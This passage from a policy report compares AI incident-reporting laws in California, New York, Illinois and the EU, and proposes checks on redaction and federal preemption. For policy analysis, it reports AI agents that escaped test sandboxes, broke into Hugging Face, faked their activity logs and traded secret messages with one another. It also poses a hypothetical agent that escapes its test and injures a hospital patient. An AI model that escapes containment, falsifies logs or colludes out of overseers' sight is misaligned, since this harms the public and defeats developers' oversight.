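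If so, an incident notice would be fairly safe from legal challenge, because it would state what a model did and when. The catastrophic-risk assessments in the July FRONTIER Act's transparency reports would be easier to challenge. A developer might argue that the government was forcing it to describe its product as a possible cause of mass death, a prediction that experts dispute. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI made both free speech and trade secret claims when it sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

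Congress could reduce the legal risk by requiring companies to supply facts and having the agency write the conclusions. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make a company speak, but it doesn't prevent the government from publishing its own findings.

### When security becomes an excuse

*United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the best-known American case on state secrets, concerned an accident report. In 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia, killing nine people. Three of the widows sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over its report, citing national security. The Supreme Court accepted that claim without reading the report. When the families finally obtained a copy in 2000, it showed that the plane had not been fitted with heat shields, which would have reduced the risk of an engine fire. It gave no details of the secret equipment. An appeals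 court later rejected the families' claim of fraud, reasoning that the report could still have revealed something useful about the aircraft.

An AI company would have similar opportunities to hide negligence. In August OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Disclosing that delay embarrasses OpenAI but doesn't help an attacker. A company that wanted to hide such a delay could try to redact the whole incident timeline as cybersecurity information.

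The cryptography findings are less clear-cut. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. Those dates might help rivals work out how capable the companies' unreleased models are, but they would also show how long the companies and the government waited before warning the public. An independent reviewer could read the dates in private and decide whether publishing only the month would be safe.

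Government agencies have their own reasons for secrecy. The NSA protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it may benefit from keeping a weakness secret. Christopher Soghoian, quoted by Wheatley, complained that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He compares the NSA's part in this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he thinks the government handled the encryption problem well. If the public doesn't know which models officials stopped, it can't judge whether those officials were being careful or favouring one company.

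### Checks on redaction

The agency should require a written reason for each redaction, stating what harm a reader could do with the missing fact. An acceptable reason would be "This sentence describes a flaw that the maker has not fixed", which also shows that the reason expires once the flaw is fixed. A general label such as "cybersecurity" would not be enough. Federal agencies already have to give similar explanations in many FOIA lawsuits, where they list the documents they have withheld and justify each decision.

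Every redaction also needs an end date or a review date. One precedent is the main federal chemicals law, which since 2016 has limited most confidentiality claims to ten years unless the company justifies them again. The Environmental Protection Agency must also review at least a quarter of most kinds of new claim.

Random checks like these can be effective even when the reviewer has few staff. If BigLab made 12 improper redactions and the reviewer had a one-in-four chance of checking each, there would be about a 3 per cent chance (0.75^12) that all 12 escaped review. For the checks to be effective, the company would still need to face a penalty when the reviewer caught an improper redaction.

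The reviewer must be hard to dismiss. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably remove anyone in the executive branch who ordered the release of an embarrassing record. Federal judges have life tenure and can read a disputed passage in private, but they are slow and often defer to the government on national security. A practical arrangement would be for a reviewer inside the agency to decide within 30 days, and for a judge to hear any appeal.

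Congress and its auditors at the Government Accountability Office should be able to read the unredacted records, including the agency's reasons for withholding. Access should extend to senior members of both parties, since the majority may not want to expose a president of its own party. They could read the most sensitive files in a secure room instead of receiving copies that could be stolen.

The table applies these checks to each ground. The 30-, 90- and 120-day limits follow Project Zero and the SEC, and the other periods are suggestions.

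| Ground | What the agency would withhold | For how long | Who would review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfixed software flaw | The flaw and the steps of the attack | Until 30 days after a fix, or 90 days in total if there is none | The agency's reviewer |
| Model weakness with no reliable fix | The exact wording or method, but not the kind of failure | One year at a time | The agency's reviewer, with outside experts |
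| Weakness in widely used cryptography | The method of attack | Until critical systems have moved to a replacement, with a review every six months | A judge on appeal, and Congress in private |
| Defences of model weights | Network layouts and detection methods | Until the company replaces them | The agency's reviewer and government auditors |
| Theft of model weights | The fact of the theft, if announcing it would endanger the public or national security | Up to 120 days | The US attorney general, in writing, and then a judge |
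| Trade secrets | Training methods and code; names of unreleased models | While they remain secret, with a new justification every two years; six months at most for names | The agency's reviewer, with random checks by auditors |
| Personal data | Names, private conversations and medical details | Normally permanently | The agency's reviewer, and a judge on appeal |
| Open criminal case | Facts that could alert a suspect | 60 days at a time, until the case ends | A judge, at a prosecutor's request |
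| Compelled speech | Nothing factual; companies would not have to publish opinions on disputed questions | Permanently, unless the company volunteers them | The courts |

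## What state and European reporting laws show so far

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) began requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents on 1 January 2026, a year ahead of the New York and Illinois laws. It is therefore the only US reporting law that real incidents have tested. The European Union has imposed a broader reporting duty since August 2025 but could not fine companies for ignoring it until August 2026.

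### California's first year

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, requires only four things in a report: the date, the reason the law covers the event, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

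Both developers and the public can submit reports through the office's online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Officials must review what developers send and may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Nobody can obtain the reports under the state's public-records law. The office will send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year, starting on 1 January 2027.

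Very few events qualify for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition of a critical safety incident, and that three of its four categories require actual harm. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* notes, for example, that unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy a company's best model, and the company would not have to report it to the state unless somebody was hurt. The July FRONTIER Act removed the requirement that death or injury result.

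Only the fourth category, deception, could have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the emergency office, said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

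Arnold and Llerena were less certain. The law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. They thought the harder condition to meet was that the deception must demonstrate materially higher catastrophic risk. They also noted in July that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

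Some of that evidence arrived after the hearing, in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left one another secret messages, and 700 had joined the attack. These findings make the deception much easier to establish, though a company could still dispute the effect on catastrophic risk. The state had reached its view without the facts it needed, partly because under its law developers judge those facts before they file anything.

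OpenAI also restricted the researchers to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since opened his own investigation. SB 53's reporting section gives the emergency office no power to demand logs or question engineers.

There seems to be no public count of the reports California has received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Companies could be complying without having filed any reports, because few events meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. But the emergency office could then correctly tell legislators in January that it had reviewed no such incidents in 2026, even though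 the governor's staff counted "dozens" of escapes from test environments that year.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement California's law, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose those precautions, and gives officials ways to check the companies' claims. The study concludes that the state still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

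The law's publication duties have been more useful so far than its incident reporting. In September, the Midas Project, an outside watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The allegation is not a legal finding, but the watchdog could make it because OpenAI's commitments were public. Outsiders have no incident reports to check in the same way.

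Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted this kind of enforcement. The group argued that without a systematic way to verify compliance, the state would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. AEI views the approach more favourably and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The first year supports both positions, because companies' published commitments helped outsiders but the duty to report incidents missed the events that prompted the debate.

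California is already trying to strengthen its AI law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, which opposed a stricter state bill in 2024, has asked for a stronger law. On 18 November the state released recommendations for broader incident reporting, baseline safety standards and independent testing throughout a model's development. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that the recommendations would let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Legislators would still have to pass most of these measures into law.

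### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Reports under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the office will ask for the same four items as California but can also write rules. Those rules could require follow-up reports after an incident, according to PolicyRisk. New York could therefore ask for a cause or a failed safeguard without passing another law.

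Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, requires developers to report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). It was the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the law's main duties begin only in 2028. Wilson Sonsini says most provisions start in January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits on a separate schedule, so incident reporting appears to start in January 2027.

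The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, if their general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It would therefore cover LeanLab, the hypothetical company with the efficient training method, if LeanLab sold its model in Europe.

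A code of practice from July 2025 sets the reporting deadlines. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

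The five-day category is the most relevant to American legislators because it covers cyberattacks and stolen model weights even when nobody is injured. It fits the Hugging Face break-in far better than anything in the three state laws. OpenAI could still have disputed how the reporting duty applied to the model it had not yet released.

A separate reporting duty in the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules, so companies will have nothing to report under it until at least December 2027.

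| Law | Who receives reports | Deadline | What the public gets | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly anonymised summary, first due 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly anonymised report from January 2028 | 1 January 2027 |
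| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Probably a yearly summary at most, since the law follows California's | Apparently 1 January 2027 for incidents; later for audits |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | AI Office | Two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | No duty to publish incident reports | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
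| EU, high-risk systems | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; two for the gravest cases | No duty to publish incident reports | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

European incident reports are more detailed than American ones, but the public won't see any more of them. The AI Office publishes the code, guidance for companies and a list of signatories. It doesn't have to publish incident reports, and the Act requires officials to protect the confidential information in them. If OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, no public register would show it.

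A US agency might have access to information that the public can't see. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act, which lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with other governments under suitable agreements. They criticise some US states for restricting what their officials can pass on. For example, California's statute expressly lets officials send incident reports to the federal government but does not mention the summaries that large developers must file about risks from internal use of their models. Those summaries could contain the earliest signs of a dangerous model.

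Expertise is scarce in all these offices. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie study, one has since joined California's emergency office, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) doubts that Illinois can run a complicated audit programme for companies based elsewhere, especially because its law gives officials no express power to write the detailed rules. Companies will choose and pay their auditors, and Illinois has no licensing system for disciplining lenient ones. Bullock also says that xAI complied with California's law by publishing a cursory safety framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

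### One national rule or a federal minimum

Congress could replace the state laws or add to them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act was narrower and would have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains why even that wording was hard to apply. A court could treat a state chatbot law as regulating development if the law required a company to change how it trained the model, even if the law seemed to concern a finished product.

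The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban again. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so the sponsors evidently meant to displace existing laws too. States would keep general laws, such as those on fraud, along with rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children, and control over their own purchases.

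This is close to what Bullock, writing about the earlier draft, called one-to-one preemption, in which Congress removes state rules on a subject only if it replaces them with strong federal ones. Bullock considered that a reasonable trade because a federal agency would have far more staff, legal authority and experience of writing technical rules. The national security case is also strong, because if a foreign government stole BigLab's weights, the state emergency office could do little with the report except forward it to the FBI.

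A single national definition would also make incident counts comparable, and a single agency could see when the same weakness had appeared at several companies. These are good reasons to create a federal reporting system but weaker reasons to abolish the state ones, because a federal agency could do all of this while California continued to receive its own copy of the reports.

The argument for limiting the states is stronger where their rules would undermine a federal one. If the federal agency withheld the details of a software flaw for 90 days while the maker prepared a fix, and a state published the same report after 30, attackers would have the details before many users had a fix. Congress could prevent this by barring states from publishing anything the federal agency has temporarily withheld, while leaving state reporting requirements in place.

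The revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would instead set a federal minimum and leave stronger state laws in place. The main argument for this approach is that states can correct mistakes sooner. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law missed a major incident in July 2026, and the state published proposed fixes by November. Congress passed no frontier AI law in that time. If the July FRONTIER Act had been in force, California could not have acted on its proposals for broader incident reports or mandatory independent testing.

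Even if the federal bill had blocked the state from asking about a dangerous model, the state might still have been able to order a shutdown. That power doesn't obviously fall under transparency, auditing or incident reporting, and the bill's limits on other emergency restrictions apply only to federal officials.

State laws also protect against a federal agency that does nothing, since a president cannot dismiss a state attorney general. The July bill would preserve part of this protection by letting state attorneys general enforce its provisions, but that would not help if the federal duties were too narrow.

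*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns of a more basic risk in the July bill, which does not tie its ban on state laws to the survival of the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency sections, perhaps on free-speech grounds, the ban could remain permanently, leaving neither federal nor state rules on the subject. One added sentence could make the ban lapse whenever the federal duties do.

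If Congress never sets a national standard for reporting AI incidents, every state could end up with its own law, as happened with data breaches. California's data-breach law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every state had one. Congress still hasn't passed a general national law. Americans now learn of many breaches that companies would once have kept quiet, but a company that loses data on customers across the country has to check 50 definitions of personal information and many different deadlines. Only three state laws cover frontier AI so far, though CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

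### One incident in three states

Law firms disagree about how bad the duplication already is. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says the three statutes use the same core template, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork".

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, BigLab's staff establish that an agent has left its test environment and shut down a Chicago hospital's drug-dispensing system. One patient was injured, but the danger has passed. A loss of control that injures someone meets the definition in all three states. The hours in the table are invented, and the deadlines assume that every state counts from that morning.

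| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the report goes | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Report due | 16 March | 4 March, 9 a.m. | 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| Legal review and drafting | 3 hours, mostly copying | 8 hours, as the first report written | 3 hours, mostly copying |

BigLab would spend, say, 200 hours working out what the agent did, which it would need to do even if no law existed. The reports would take another 14 hours. If only New York required a report, it would take eight hours, so the duplication adds six hours, or about 3 per cent of the total. At $500 an hour for lawyers, the extra hours would cost $3,000. Adding a federal report with the same contents would cost perhaps another $1,500.

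The cost stays this small only if the states use the same definition. Suppose California adopts a broader one, Illinois adds near misses and New York changes nothing. At the rate assumed earlier, BigLab's agents step outside their tasks 1,200 times a year. If a lawyer needs an hour to test each event against one definition, three definitions take 3,600 hours instead of 1,200. The extra 2,400 hours cost $1.2 million a year, most of it spent on events that BigLab never reports to anyone.

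BigLab's revenue is about $3 billion a year, so even this is only 0.04 per cent of it. The demands on its engineers could matter more. Three sets of officials might phone with different questions during the first 72 hours, when the few engineers who could answer them are trying to contain the agent. BigLab might also correct its report to one state and forget to correct the others, which could later look like concealment.

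If BigLab wrongly decides that an event doesn't need to be reported, it could break three laws at once. The Future of Privacy Forum puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. But a company that wants to hide an incident has to deceive several offices, any of which could investigate.

Congress could remove most of the duplicate paperwork without removing the state duties. Factories must report toxic emissions to both the Environmental Protection Agency and their state, but in participating states they file once online and the system forwards the report. A federal AI agency could offer a similar form, with a few extra questions for any state that wanted them. Officials could also agree on one contact person for the first few days, so that BigLab's engineers answered each question only once.

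California's law already lets the state's emergency office accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if the federal requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses this route complies with state law by meeting the federal requirements, and breaks state law if it fails to meet them. New York's office can also approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

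If Congress passed a reporting law at least as strict as California's, a developer could satisfy both governments with one federal report, and California could still penalise a company that didn't file. The July FRONTIER Act would probably meet that standard, because its triggers are broader than California's and its deadline is shorter. Moran's bill might not, because it has no general category for deaths or injuries. The voluntary October guidance also lacks one.
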